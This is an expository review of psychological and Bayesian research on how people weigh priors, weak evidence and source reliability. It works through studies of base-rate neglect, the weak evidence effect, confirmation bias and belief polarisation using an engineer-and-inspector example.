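*Base rate neglect and conservatism in probabilistic reasoning* (Howe, Perfors and colleagues, 2022) found that people gave less weight to their own priors than to priors supplied by an experimenter. This counts against the idea that people discount the priors in urn tasks, which are usually the experimenter's, because they have no stake in them. The researchers asked 107 people what proportion of the chips in a bag were red, with no hint beforehand. Each person drew a histogram showing how likely they thought each proportion from 0% to 100% was, saw four red chips and one blue, and drew the histogram again.

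A histogram of someone's beliefs contains information that a single number leaves out. Suppose two people both expect a third of the chips in a bag to be red on average. One thinks the bag is almost all one colour, probably blue, and the other thinks it is a mixture with somewhat more blue than red. After seeing one red chip, the first person should expect more than 70% of the chips to be red, and the second only 43%. A researcher who had asked each of them for only one number would think that at least one had made a mistake.

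Howe and colleagues modelled the prior people used as a blend of the one they had drawn and a flat prior, which treats every proportion as equally likely. Most people gave their own drawing little or no weight. They also responded to the five chips as if they had seen somewhat fewer. People who neglected their prior more were not clearly better or worse at using the evidence.

In two more experiments, Howe and colleagues told participants what the prior was, and people neglected it less. One of these experiments used the average prior that the first group had drawn, so the prior's shape doesn't explain the difference. However, the first group knew nothing about the bag, and their average histogram was nearly flat, with a small peak at half red. Abandoning such a guess is very different from abandoning an opinion based on experience.

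The experiment by Chan and colleagues suggests the same thing, since people gave the prior more weight once they had time to count the squares in the grid. The weight seems to depend on how exactly people know the prior, and a stated figure is as exact as a counted one. Everyone did the trials with grids shown for a quarter of a second first, so practice could explain some of the change.

### The weak evidence effect

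Supporting evidence can also lower confidence when nobody has stated a prior. Philip Fernbach, Adam Darlow and Steven Sloman reported in 2011 that weak evidence for a prediction can make people think it less likely (Brown University, 2011). In one problem, people judged how likely it was that at least a fifth of American cars would be hybrid or electric by 2025. Those who first read that a bill passed by the Senate offered buyers a $250 tax credit gave lower answers than those who had not, although a separate group rated the credit as evidence in favour.

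The paper's abstract, reproduced in the online discussion *Weak supporting evidence can undermine belief*, lists five experiments. In one, on the 2010 American elections, the evidence that Republicans would win the House of Representatives was a Colorado newspaper's endorsement of a single Republican candidate (New Hampshire Public Radio, 2013). Such evidence made people less willing to gamble on the outcome, so it affected their choices as well as their stated probabilities. Two more experiments found the same effect in everyday situations.

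Fernbach and his colleagues attribute the effect to attention. A person who reads about the tax credit thinks about whether it could change the nation's cars, decides that it could not, and forgets other possible causes, such as petrol prices and better batteries. Someone who hasn't read about it has a vaguer but fuller set of causes in mind.

The attention account differs from base-rate neglect. Neglect pulls beliefs towards 50%, so it can lower the probability people give an outcome only if they already think it more likely than not. The attention account could also make an unlikely outcome seem even less likely.

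Readers of the online discussion objected that people normally offer their best evidence when arguing for something, so a weak argument suggests that no strong one exists, and lowering one's estimate can be rational. *The paradoxical nature of easily improvable evidence* (2022) presents a mathematical model of research in which weak evidence lowers a perfectly rational observer's belief, even though the only bias is in which results get reported. Fernbach and his colleagues say in their abstract that their second experiment ruled out this explanation.

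In *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect*, Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2021) tested the effect directly with a game. Five hidden sticks measure between 1 and 9 inches, and a judge must decide whether their average length is above 5. One contestant can see the sticks and may reveal one to the judge. He wins if the judge says "longer". Taken alone, a 6-inch stick is weak evidence in his favour. But if he would always show his longest stick, the other four are at most 6 inches. Assuming lengths are spread evenly over the range, the average of all five is then probably about 4 inches, and the judge should decide against him.

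Of 723 participants, 67% expected contestants to show their strongest stick. After seeing weak evidence, this group gave an average judgement of 35 on a scale where 50 is neutral and higher numbers favour the contestant. The other 33% averaged 50, so the weak evidence did not shift their average judgement.

This repeats the weak evidence effect in a new setting, but only among people who had a good reason for it. Barnett and colleagues first asked everyone which stick each contestant would show, and the question may have prompted some to think about strategy. The result doesn't refute the attention account, because a stick is not a cause that could draw attention away from other causes. But it does mean that losing confidence in a claim after an advocate argues weakly for it is not in itself an error. The engineer could properly treat a mild "probably leaking" from a salesman of new pumps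 as evidence against a leak.

### Resets after uninformative evidence

A report that carries no information shows base-rate neglect most clearly, because any change in belief must come from how a person treats the prior. The confidence of the engineer with a d of 0.6 would fall from 80% to 70% after hearing from an inspector who is right half the time.

Older studies disagree about whether uninformative evidence weakens people's beliefs. When Kahneman and Tversky described a man in terms that suited lawyers and engineers equally well, the median answer was 50% whichever profession was more common in the pool. Some later experiments replicated this, while others found that people kept to the base rate. In Troutman and Shanteau (1977), people whose estimates averaged 69.9% after earlier beads lowered them to an average of 66.9% after a sample containing no beads. Labella and Koehler (2004)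 found no such weakening when people revised their estimates bead by bead. Beads that were equally common in both boxes left estimates unchanged, and a pair of beads that cancelled out made people more confident, as though they had given more weight to the bead that supported their view.

Albertazzi, Pin and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Yourself*, looked at individual answers and found that many people jump to 50% rather than drift towards it. Their 379 participants in Siena judged which of two suspects was a thief, or which of two urns was in use, over ten rounds. In each round, the clue had a 45% chance of pointing to the true answer, a 30% chance of pointing to the other, and a 25% chance of favouring neither. Participants knew these figures and could see all their earlier clues.

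For one group, the uninformative clues were details of the investigation that named neither suspect. A second group had the same story, but a message told them there was no new information. A third group drew balls from the urns, with white balls as the uninformative signal. Albertazzi and colleagues then sorted people by the rule that best fitted their answers.

| Form of the uninformative signal | Average change in belief | People whose best-fitting rule resets to 50% | People whose best-fitting rule leaves the belief unchanged |
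|---|---|---|---|
| Detail in the story | 14 points | 37% | 47% |
| White ball | 10 points | 22% | 66% |
| "No new information" | 5 points | 9% | 83% |

An average d can therefore come from two very different kinds of people. If everyone in a group starts at 80%, and 22% of them reset to 50% while the rest don't move, the average answer is 73%, the same as if everyone had a d of 0.73.

Someone who says 50% after an irrelevant clue may still hold her earlier belief and mean only that the clue favours neither side. To check, Albertazzi and colleagues looked at what people said when an informative clue came next. In the story and urn groups, the answers were close to what Bayes' rule gives for someone starting from 50%, and 16 to 19 points away from what it gives for someone starting from her earlier belief. So people didn't simply return to their earlier beliefs. But they may have been judging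 each clue on its own for a round or two, which would produce the same answers.

### When the two biases meet

Overweighting supporting evidence and underweighting the prior pull an answer in opposite directions, as in Charness and Dave's experiment. The engineer who starts at 80% and hears "leaking" from a 70% reliable inspector should reach 90%. If she gives her prior a weight of only 0.6 (d = 0.6) and the report its correct weight of 1, she reaches 84%. She would reach 90% if she gave the report a weight of 1.65. If the inspector says "sound", she would need to give that report a weight of only 0.35 to reach the correct 63%. If she used both of these weights, a researcher who tested her only with this prior and this inspector would find her answers perfectly Bayesian, despite her two large biases.

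The weight that cancels the neglect depends on the prior and on the report.

| Prior | Reliability of the supporting report | Weight needed if d = 0.6 | Weight needed if d = 0.88 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 70% | 1.19 | 1.06 |
| 80% | 70% | 1.65 | 1.20 |
| 95% | 70% | 2.39 | 1.42 |
| 80% | 55% | 3.76 | 1.83 |
| 80% | 90% | 1.25 | 1.08 |

These figures suggest that neglect should have the larger effect when the prior is strong and the report is weak. People tend to overrate weak signals, but not by enough to prevent this. At 55% reliability, the curve that Augenblick and colleagues fitted gives a weight of 1.29, well below both figures in the table.

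Benjamin conjectures that the bias towards supporting evidence dominates when the prior is near 50% and base-rate neglect dominates when it is extreme, though he knew of no experiment on how the two interact. This follows if the extra weight on supporting evidence is constant. For example, if people give supporting reports a weight of 1.2 and the prior log-odds a weight (d) of 0.6, a supporting report that is 70% reliable makes them overconfident when their prior is below about 60% and underconfident when it is higher. But Pitz and his colleagues found that the difference between the effects of supporting and contrary chips grew with confidence. If the extra weight rises in proportion to the prior log-odds, both biases grow at the same rate as the prior becomes more extreme, and which one is larger depends only on the strength of the report.

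Experiments that give confident people weak supporting evidence have conflicting results. Griffin and Tversky's participants gave answers below the prior, while Pitz's often raised their estimates too much. One difference is that Griffin and Tversky stated a prior and asked for one answer, whereas Pitz's participants revised a running estimate of their own. When Pitz later hid people's previous estimates, the bias towards supporting evidence almost vanished. Ashinoff's participants had a record of the beads in front of them, and they neglected their priors. People may plausibly hold on to an answer they can see and discount a prior they have to recall or take from the instructions. However, this explanation relies on comparing experiments that differ in many other ways, and the comparison of 0.88 for sequential tasks with 0.60 for single answers has the same weakness.

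The contrast between stated and self-formed priors is even less secure. Howe and colleagues compared the two within one design and found that people gave less weight to priors they had formed themselves. But Liu's participants, who formed their own views about unemployment and museum visitors, held on to them too firmly. People have reasons for a belief about real facts that they lack for a guess about a bag of chips, and none of these experiments varied whether people had such reasons.

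Ambiguity may matter more than any of this. Benjamin and colleagues argue that confirmation bias depends on ambiguity and that neglect of the prior does not. The data from Siena fit this only partly, because Albertazzi and colleagues report confirmation bias after clues that named a suspect, even though the meaning of those clues was plain, and resets after clues that named nobody. Both errors appeared within the same ten rounds, so a person's confidence could depend as much on whether the latest clue was informative as on the overall evidence.

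## Should agreement with a prior belief make a source more credible?

So far the engineer has known how often the inspector is right. More often she would have to work that out herself, ideally by checking his past reports against the pumps' actual condition. If she has no such record, she can only compare what he says with what she already believes. Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow (2018), in *How good is your evidence and how would you know?*, call the first method outcome-based updating and the second expectation-based updating.

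When a source's reliability is unknown, Bayes' rule requires you to trust it somewhat more if it agrees with what you already believe, even though this sounds like confirmation bias.

### An inspector who may be guessing

The philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann published the best-known model of this problem in 2003. In their model, a reliable source always reports the truth and an unreliable one answers at random. The listener doesn't know which kind she is dealing with, so each report changes her beliefs about both the hypothesis and the source.

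Suppose the engineer is 80% sure there is a leak and thinks the inspector is equally likely to be always right or to decide each report by tossing a coin. There are then four possible situations, since there may or may not be a leak and the inspector may be either type. Bayes' rule multiplies the probability of each situation by the chance that the inspector would give the report he gave in that situation, then rescales the results to add up to 100%.

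| Pump | Inspector | Before the report | After "leaking" | After "sound" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking | Always right | 40% | 61.5% | 0% |
| Leaking | Guessing | 40% | 30.8% | 57.1% |
| Sound | Always right | 10% | 0% | 28.6% |
| Sound | Guessing | 10% | 7.7% | 14.3% |

If he says "leaking", her probability of a leak rises to 92% (the first two rows) and her trust in him, meaning the probability that he is always right, rises from 50% to 62%. If he says "sound", the probability of a leak falls to 57% and her trust falls to 29%. She should therefore trust him about twice as much if he agrees with her as if he disagrees, even if she has no wish to protect her opinion.

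The general formula shows what this depends on. Let h be her prior, r her trust, and a the chance that a guesser says "leaking". After a report of "leaking",

new trust = h × r / (h × r + a × (1 − r))

Agreement raises trust only if h is greater than a, meaning that a reliable source would have been more likely to agree than an unreliable one. Suppose the engineer suspects that the inspector, if unreliable, is a flatterer who tells clients what they expect 90% of the time. If he reports "leaking", her trust in him should fall slightly, from 50% to 47%. If he reports "sound", her trust should rise to 67% and her probability of a leak should fall to 27%.

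### Koehler's argument and the incentive to agree

Jonathan Koehler applied this reasoning to scientists in *The Influence of Prior Beliefs on Scientific Judgments of Evidence Quality* (1993). He found that they rated studies more highly when the results agreed with their views, and he argued that a correct account of belief revision has to include beliefs about the source. Good studies are more likely to reach the truth, so a scientist who thinks a hypothesis is probably true should expect good studies to support it more often than poor ones. The scientist should also take an unexpected result as a sign that something went wrong.

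How much more credible an agreeing study should seem depends on how sure the scientist already is and on how common and how reliable good studies are. Suppose good studies are right 75% of the time, poor ones are right 50% of the time, and half of all studies are good. A scientist who is 80% sure of the hypothesis should then give an agreeing study a 57% chance of being good and a disagreeing one 41%. A scientist who is 50% sure should rate them equally. If the methods section already settles how good a study is, its result shouldn't change that rating.

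Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro argue in *Media Bias and Reputation* (2006) that readers who can't check a newspaper's facts will reasonably treat reports that fit their expectations as a sign of quality. A newspaper that wants a reputation for accuracy therefore has a reason to slant its reports towards what readers already believe, even if those readers want only the truth.

For example, the engineer might think an inspector is equally likely to be infallible or right 90% of the time. Suppose he is in fact right 90% of the time, and his tests suggest that the pump is sound. Given the same 80% prior that it leaks, he is 69% sure that it is sound. If she assumes that he reports what his tests show, she will be 52% confident that he is infallible if he says "leaking", but only 43% if he says "sound", so saying "leaking" is better for his reputation. But if she is going to open the pump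 the next day, a wrong report would reveal that he is fallible, and he does better to report honestly. Gentzkow and Shapiro accordingly predict less slant where readers soon learn the truth.

An engineer who understood all this would discount an inspector's agreement with her. Once the inspectors who are 90% accurate misreport about 23% of their "sound" findings as "leaking", they say "leaking" 80% of the time, as often as an infallible inspector would. Neither report then changes her trust in the inspector.

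### Olsson's variant

Erik Olsson's model (2011) has the listener spread her belief over every degree of reliability, from 100% down to 0%, where a source always says the opposite of the truth. *Formal models of source reliability* (Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn, 2020) compares the two models in detail. When a report supports the hypothesis, Olsson's listener multiplies her odds on it by M / (1 − M), where M is the average of the reliabilities she considers possible. She also reweights each possible reliability x by the chance that such a source would have given that report, which is x × h + (1 − x) × (1 − h), where h is the probability she gave the hypothesis before the report.

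Suppose she starts with mild trust, giving each level of reliability a probability proportional to that level, so that her trust averages 67%. A report of "leaking" raises her probability of a leak from 80% to 89% and her average trust to 72%. A report of "sound" lowers her probability of a leak to 67% and her average trust to 58%. As in Bovens and Hartmann's model, she trusts the source more when it agrees with her prior belief and less when it disagrees.

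The models give different results when a source contradicts itself. Suppose the inspector says "leaking", then "sound", then "leaking" about the same pump. In Bovens and Hartmann's model, he can't be infallible, so he must be guessing, and the engineer's confidence that the pump leaks should return to 80%. In Olsson's model, he may be right two times in three, and his three reports together raise her confidence to 86%.

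Merdes and colleagues point out an awkward consequence of Olsson's wider range. If M falls below 50%, the listener treats a report of "sound" as evidence of a leak, so whether a report counts for or against a hypothesis depends on a prior about the source that the listener may choose freely.

### Counting the same agreement twice

After one report, the engineer's beliefs about the pump and the inspector's reliability are no longer independent. If the pump is sound, an inspector who said "leaking" must have been guessing, but if it is leaking, he is probably reliable. Joint updating keeps track of this link by carrying all four rows of the table forward to the next report.

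Suppose instead that she remembers only the two totals, 92% for a leak and 62% for the inspector, and treats them as unrelated. The table compares the two methods.

| Reports so far | Leak, joint | Trust, joint | Leak, separate | Trust, separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Leaking" | 92% | 62% | 92% | 62% |
| "Leaking", "leaking" | 95% | 76% | 98% | 75% |
| "Leaking", "sound" | 80% | 0% | 74% | 20% |
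| "Sound", "leaking" | 80% | 0% | 71% | 31% |
| "Sound", "sound" | 44% | 44% | 43% | 26% |

A second "leaking" should multiply the odds by only 1.7, because she already knows that if the pump is sound, the inspector is guessing. If she keeps separate beliefs about the pump and the inspector, she multiplies the odds by 4.2, and the odds on a leak end up at 50 to 1 instead of 20 to 1. Her opinion of the pump raised her trust in him, and she then gives his next report more weight, as though that trust had an independent source. Lord, Ross and Lepper, whose experiment on capital punishment appears in the next section, identified much the same fault. They accepted that people should interpret evidence in the light of what they know, but objected to people then using the interpreted evidence to strengthen the belief that had shaped the interpretation.

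The order of the reports also starts to matter. Under joint updating it never does.

Keeping separate beliefs about a claim and its source can even make contrary evidence raise confidence in the claim. Suppose an engineer is 99% sure of a leak and uses Olsson's model with the same starting trust of 67%. If she updates the two beliefs jointly, three reports of "sound" from one inspector lower her confidence in the leak to 96%. If she keeps them separate, the first two reports lower it to 98.0% and also push her trust in the inspector below 50%, so the third report raises her confidence in the leak to 98.6%.

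### Five biases from one shortcut

In *Confirmation bias emerges from an approximation to Bayesian reasoning*, Pilgrim, Sanborn and colleagues (2024) built a general theory on this shortcut. They call it BIASR, for Bayesian updating with an Independence Approximation and Source Reliability. A person in the model updates both beliefs correctly after each report, then forgets how they are linked before the next one. In most of their simulations, a reliable source is right 75% of the time and an unreliable one 50%, and the person starts out thinking the source is equally likely to be either. These are the results for runs of five reports with those figures.

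| Starting belief | Reports | Joint updating | Separate beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | Five for, from one source | 97% | 99% |
| 80% | Five against, from one source | 32% | 36% |
| 50% | Five for, then five against from a second source | 50% | 81% |
| 80% | The same ten reports | 80% | 97% |
| 20% | The same ten reports | 20% | 13% |

The first two rows show what Pilgrim and colleagues call biased assimilation, in which beliefs end up too favourable to the original view whether the evidence supports or contradicts it. The third row shows belief perseverance, in which early evidence outweighs later evidence of the same strength. The last two rows show attitude polarisation, in which the same reports move two people's beliefs further apart.

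A fourth bias is judging agreeable sources more reliable. This is partly correct, as Koehler argued, but keeping separate beliefs about the claim and the source greatly exaggerates it. After five contrary reports, joint updating raises trust in the source from 50% to 61%, because a guesser rarely gives the same answer five times. With separate beliefs, trust falls to 34%. The fifth bias is a preference for reading agreeable sources. Pilgrim and colleagues assume that people choose the source they expect to learn most from, and a person who judges her opponents unreliable expects to learn little from them. With joint updating, agreeable and opposing sources remain about equally worth consulting.

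These effects vary widely in size. The error is only 4 points after five contrary reports and disappears after ten, when both methods give about 6%. When the reliable source is infallible, as in the engineer's case, two contrary reports produce a slight error in the other direction. The large effects come from sequences in which one source builds up a belief and another then contradicts it.

The shortcut also seems to remove most of the benefit of revising trust. Merdes and colleagues simulated listeners who started undecided, heard ten reports from one source and kept their beliefs about the claim and the source separate. With either Olsson's model or Bovens and Hartmann's, the listeners' final beliefs were hardly more accurate than those of a listener whose trust stayed fixed at 66%. None of them recognised a habitual liar, but joint updating wouldn't have helped, because a listener with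 no other evidence can't distinguish ten identical lies from ten identical truths.

### Does joint updating ask too much of memory?

Pilgrim and colleagues think people take the shortcut because the correct method is impossible. Someone who tracks 300 yes-or-no questions and all the links between them needs a probability for each of 2^300 combinations, which is more than there are atoms in the observable universe. If she treats the questions as independent, she needs only 600 numbers.

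That argument holds for a whole picture of the world, but not for the cases in their simulations. One hypothesis and one source make four combinations, whose probabilities add up to 100%, so the engineer has to remember three numbers instead of two. Adding sources doesn't make the task unmanageable either. If each inspector works independently and reports on the same pump, she needs the probability of a leak and, for each inspector, how much she trusts him if the pump is leaking and how much if it isn't. For 300 inspectors that is 601 numbers, against 301 if she ignores the links. She could also remember how many times each man had said "leaking" and "sound". The burden becomes unmanageable only when many sources report on many overlapping questions, so that a doubt about one spreads to all the others.

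Pilgrim and colleagues partly allow for this. They say that people probably keep some links and drop others, and that we can't tell which from the memory argument alone. The link between a claim and the person who made it is among the most useful links and among those that take the least memory to keep. Pilgrim and colleagues cite research on source confusion, in which people remember a claim but misremember where they heard it, as evidence that people lose this link anyway.

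Pilgrim and colleagues also reinterpret two older experiments. In Redlawsk's, people following a simulated election read unfavourable information about their preferred candidate. Those who judged it as they read rated him more highly afterwards, while those told to memorise it and prepare to justify their choice rated him lower. In Carlson, Meloy and Russo's, people favoured a restaurant whose best feature came first, but only when they saw the features one at a time. Both results fit the idea that taking in evidence piecemeal causes the bias, but neither experiment tests whether people forget links between beliefs. Redlawsk himself thought that having to justify a choice made people more careful. To reproduce his result, Pilgrim and colleagues also had to assume that unreliable sources are right only 35% of the time.

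*The Impact of Partial Source Dependence on Belief and Reliability Revision* (Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch, 2020) provides evidence on the other side. The researchers told 100 people that three economists, one after another, were certain of a stock market crash within six months. Beforehand, participants had on average put the chance of a crash at 32% and the reliability of economists at 60%. From those figures, Bovens and Hartmann's model predicts that trust in the first economist will fall to 49% after his own report, then recover to 66% and 73% as the second and third agree with him. Participants' ratings also fell and then recovered, though Madsen and colleagues tested only the direction of the changes, not the exact figures. By the end, people rated the first economist no differently from the other two.

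Someone who had forgotten why she doubted the first economist would have no reason to trust him more when others backed him up. These participants evidently remembered the reason for their doubt, or reconstructed it. However, the task took only about five minutes, and they rated every economist again after each report, which may have prompted them to give all three the same rating. The experiment shows that people can keep track of why they doubted a source when the reports are few and recent, but not that they do so over months of reading the news.

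### When the same evidence rightly drives people apart

Polarisation once seemed the clearest proof of irrationality. If two people agree on how probable the evidence is under each hypothesis, they have the same likelihood ratio, so Bayes' rule must move their beliefs in the same direction, whatever their priors.

Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014), in *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, considered evidence whose meaning depends on a second factor. In their example, two doctors disagree about which of two diseases a patient has. High cholesterol points to the first disease if the patient's blood sugar is low and to the second if blood sugar is high. If each doctor assumes the blood sugar level that makes high cholesterol support their own diagnosis, the same test result will make both doctors surer they were right.

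They then examined every way of connecting a hypothesis, a piece of evidence and one further factor, except those where the evidence itself causes something. In each case, the two people agree on the connections and may differ only in their starting beliefs. The same evidence can move their beliefs in opposite directions if the further factor affects the evidence by a route other than the hypothesis, but not if it can affect the evidence only through the hypothesis.

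The reliability of a source is a factor of this kind, but a single report can move two people's beliefs in opposite directions only if one of them suspects that the inspector is more likely to say "leaking" when there is no leak. If both think he is guessing at worst, his "leaking" is either evidence of a leak or no evidence at all. Henderson and Gebharter explain in *The role of source reliability in belief polarisation* that two conflicting reports can divide people more easily, because each person may trust a different source.

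Suppose one inspector says "leaking" and another says "sound". An engineer who is 80% sure of a leak gives the first inspector a 50% chance of being infallible and the second a 20% chance. She therefore multiplies her odds by 3 and divides them by 1.5, which raises her belief to 89%. A colleague who starts at 20% and has the opposite trust in the two inspectors falls to 11%. If the two had agreed on how much to trust each inspector, their beliefs would have moved in the same direction or not at all. Pilgrim and colleagues' shortcut can move people in opposite directions without any difference in trust, as the last two rows of their table show. One way to tell the two explanations apart is therefore to check whether people who trust each source equally still move in opposite directions.

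Jern and colleagues offer a similar explanation for Lord, Ross and Lepper's finding that mixed evidence on the death penalty made both supporters and opponents more extreme. Suppose people expect researchers to find what those researchers already believe, and each side thinks most researchers are on the other side. A supporter might then expect a 40% chance that a study will report deterrence if the penalty deters crime, and a 10% chance if it doesn't. For her, a favourable study has a likelihood ratio of 4 (40% against 10%), and an unfavourable one has a ratio of 0.67 (60% against 90%). Reading one of each raises her belief in deterrence from 80% to 91%. An opponent who makes the mirror-image assumption goes from 20% to 9%.

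Benoît and Dubra (2019), in *Apparent Bias*, go further and argue that an unbiased Bayesian population should often polarise in the kinds of experiment that have found polarisation. Many experiments have not found it, and an earlier version of their paper, *When do populations polarize?*, criticises rival theories for predicting either too much polarisation or too little.

### Can such models excuse anything?

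A theorist who is free to assume hidden beliefs about the source, the researchers or the patient's blood sugar can make almost any answer look rational. Nobody measured, for example, whether Lord, Ross and Lepper's supporters thought most researchers were against them. Hahn and Harris (2014) make a related complaint about research on biases. When results conflict with a supposed bias, psychologists often add conditions under which it appears, and Hahn and Harris argue that choosing such conditions after the fact makes a claim impossible to refute. A claim of rationality has the same problem if its background beliefs are chosen after the fact. But Hahn and Harris also insist that researchers need a correct model to compare people with before calling them biased, and a model that leaves out reliability is incorrect.

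The models do rule some things out. Jern and colleagues proved that any structure that allows people to move further apart also allows them to move towards each other from opposite sides. A person's expected posterior must also equal her prior, as the first section explained. Dorst points out in *Rational Polarization* that, on standard Bayesian assumptions, it is therefore irrational for people to polarise in ways they can predict in their own case, whatever their background beliefs and whomever they trust. Dorst defends such polarisation, but only by giving up the standard assumptions.

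Experimenters can also measure the extra beliefs beforehand, as Madsen and colleagues did with trust in economists, or design the evidence so that the explanations predict different answers. Kahan (2016) proposes such a design in *The Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm, Part 1*, meant to separate politically motivated reasoning from a Bayesian search for the truth.

Finally, the models limit how much more credible an agreeing source can be than a disagreeing one. If an unreliable source is equally likely to say either thing, then after one report the odds that an agreeing source is reliable can be at most the odds for a disagreeing source multiplied by the prior odds on the hypothesis. That limit is a factor of 4 for someone who is 80% sure and 1.5 for someone who is 60% sure. The engineer's inspector reaches the limit of 4 only because a reliable inspector is never wrong. People with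 no opinion on a question should trust both sides' sources equally, and if they don't, something other than their belief about the answer must be the reason.

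## Do people trust agreeable evidence more than they should?

People usually rate a study, an argument or an expert more highly when the conclusion matches what they already think. Bayes' rule allows some of this if they are unsure how reliable the source is. A gap between ratings of agreeable and disagreeable evidence is therefore an error only if it is larger than the rule allows, and few experimenters have collected the information needed to check.

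### Two studies of the death penalty

The best-known experiment on this question appears in Lord, Ross and Lepper's *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization* (1979), and Guess and Coppock's *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* (2020) describes its procedure and results in detail. Lord and colleagues surveyed 151 Stanford students about capital punishment and chose 48 with strong, consistent views, half in favour and half against. Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and the other that it doesn't. One study compared murder rates before and after states adopted the penalty, and the other compared neighbouring states with and without it. Lord and colleagues varied which method went with which result, so a difference between the methods can't explain the students' preferences between the studies.

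The students first read a short summary of one study's result and reported how far it had changed their views, on a scale from −8 to 8. Next they read a detailed account of the study, including critics' objections. They rated how well the researchers had done the study and how convincing it was, explained their ratings in writing, and again reported any change in their views. Then they did the same for the other study.

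| Average answer | Supporters | Opponents |
|---|---|---|
| How well done: study finding deterrence | 1.5 | −2.1 |
| How well done: study finding none | −1.6 | −0.3 |
| How convincing: study finding deterrence | 1.4 | −2.1 |
| How convincing: study finding none | −1.8 | 0.1 |
| Reported change in belief in deterrence, after summary finding deterrence | 1.9 | 0.7 |
| The same, after summary finding none | −0.9 | −1.6 |
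| The same, after details of study finding deterrence | 0.7 | −1.0 |
| The same, after details of study finding none | 0.7 | −0.8 |

Both groups thought the study that supported their view was better done and more convincing. After reading a study's summary, both reported moving towards its finding, though further when they already agreed with it. After reading the details, they reported moving towards their original view, whichever study they had read. Opponents, for example, said they believed in deterrence less after reading the full account of a study that found a deterrent effect.

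Some of the gap in ratings is legitimate. The students could read how the researchers had done each study, so they had less need to judge its quality by its result, but the critics raised doubts that prior beliefs help to settle. In the version of the materials that Guess and Coppock used, the state with the death penalty had the higher murder rate in eight of ten pairs of neighbouring states. Critics complained that ten other pairs might have shown the opposite, and a supporter of the death penalty has more reason than an opponent to think so. The researchers replied that a second set of pairs had given the same result in seven cases out of ten. Ratings from −8 to 8 can't be converted into probabilities, so we can't tell whether a gap of two or three points was too large.

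### From a rating to a belief

Lord and colleagues objected to students using their ratings to strengthen the belief those ratings were based on, not to the ratings themselves. Jern and colleagues point out that Lord and colleagues compared distrust of an unexpected finding to scepticism about virgin births and herbal cures for cancer.

Suppose a supporter is 80% sure of deterrence. She thinks that half of all studies are always right and the other half are no better than a coin toss, and she reads one study that finds deterrence and one that finds none. The two results cancel out, so she should stay at 80%. She should give the agreeing study a 53% chance of being one of the good ones, and the disagreeing study only 13%. If she treated these two figures as new information about the studies and weighed the results again, she would wrongly move to 91%. If good studies were right only 75% of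 the time, the correct ratings would be 55% and 39%, and the same mistake would take her only to 83%.

Suppose someone trusts two studies equally before learning that their results conflict, and thinks poor studies are equally likely to favour either side. She can then justifiably rate the study that agrees with her much higher than the other, but her belief should not change. A change in belief is therefore better evidence of error than a gap in ratings.

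Roland Fryer, Philipp Harms and Matthew Jackson modelled the same mistake in *Updating Beliefs with Ambiguous Evidence* (2013). People in their model use their current beliefs to interpret an unclear report, then remember the interpretation as if it were the report. Suppose a report fits deterrence and its absence equally well, and clear reports are right 70% of the time. Someone who is 80% sure of deterrence and reads the report as clear support moves to 90%, and someone who is 20% sure and reads it as clear opposition moves to 10%. Both should have stayed where they were. People in Rabin and Schrag's model misread evidence that plainly contradicts their beliefs, whereas here they need only resolve real ambiguity and forget that they did so. Fryer, Harms and Jackson also ran an online experiment in which people's interpretations of research summaries on climate change and the death penalty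 were related to their prior beliefs. That relation alone doesn't show an error, since a prior can properly help a reader interpret an unclear passage.

### Reported change and measured change

Lord and colleagues relied on students' own reports of how much their opinions had changed. A student who reported moving "towards deterrence" may have meant only that she still believed in it. Later researchers instead asked people for their opinions before and after showing them the evidence, and calculated the difference. According to Guess and Coppock, no replication that measured change in this way has found polarisation.

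Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) ran four studies with essays on two controversial issues. They found substantial bias in how people judged the essays, and polarisation in reported change of attitude on capital punishment. In *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, Kuhn and Lao (1996) counted only moves from a moderate position to an extreme one as real polarisation, excluding moves from neutral to moderate, and found it infrequent. Before-and-after measures can understate polarisation, though, because researchers often select people with strong views, who start near the end of the scale and have little room to become more extreme.

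Guess and Coppock repeated the original procedure online with 50 supporters and 68 opponents. Supporters rated the study that found deterrence as 3.2 points better conducted than the other study, and opponents rated it as 2.8 points worse. Both groups again reported that their views had become more extreme, and in most comparisons the reported change was two to three times as large as the Stanford students'. The original finding replicates very well when researchers measure it the original way.

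Guess and Coppock also objected that every student in the original experiment saw one study on each side, which left no group with different evidence for comparison. This objection applies to both ways of measuring change. They therefore made their replication part of a larger experiment, with 686 participants by the corrected count in *Errata on Guess and Coppock (2020)*. They randomly assigned people to read two reports for deterrence, two against, one of each, or a pair in which one or both were inconclusive.

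Guess and Coppock estimate that reading two reports for deterrence instead of two against it raised belief in deterrence by about one point on a seven-point scale, among both supporters and opponents. Reading one report on each side, instead of two inconclusive reports, raised belief in both groups by about 0.3 points. Contrary reports had larger estimated effects than agreeable ones. Compared with a mixed pair, two contrary reports moved supporters by 0.7 points and opponents by 0.6, while two agreeable reports moved supporters by 0.2 and opponents by 0.4. These differences are imprecisely estimated, and supporters had less room to move up the scale than down.

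People from the same pool, reading the same materials, rated the contrary study much worse than the one that agreed with them, but still shifted their beliefs toward its conclusion. A low rating therefore doesn't mean that someone ignored the evidence, and studies that measure only ratings can't show how much weight people gave it.

Averages could still hide a minority who moved the wrong way, as Guess and Coppock acknowledge. *Confronting Core Issues* describes a search for such cases among people's most deeply held opinions, in which the language model GPT-3 wrote arguments against each participant's position. Attitudes polarised only when the arguments were contentious and vitriolic. Readers may reasonably trust an abusive writer less, but distrust alone only justifies giving the argument less weight. To justify moving the other way, they would also have to take the abuse as a sign of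 a weak case.

An older experiment found polarisation after a single piece of evidence. As Jern and colleagues describe it, Batson (1975) gave people a story in which church leaders covered up evidence that Jesus was not the son of God. Less religious readers became less certain of Christian beliefs, and more religious readers became more certain. Jern and colleagues show that this could be consistent with Bayes' rule if believers expect people to challenge a true faith more often than a false one, though nobody asked Batson's participants whether they expected this. With the probabilities Jern and colleagues chose, a believer's confidence rises from 82% to 87% and a sceptic's falls from 18% to 14%.

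### Two tests that can't both be right

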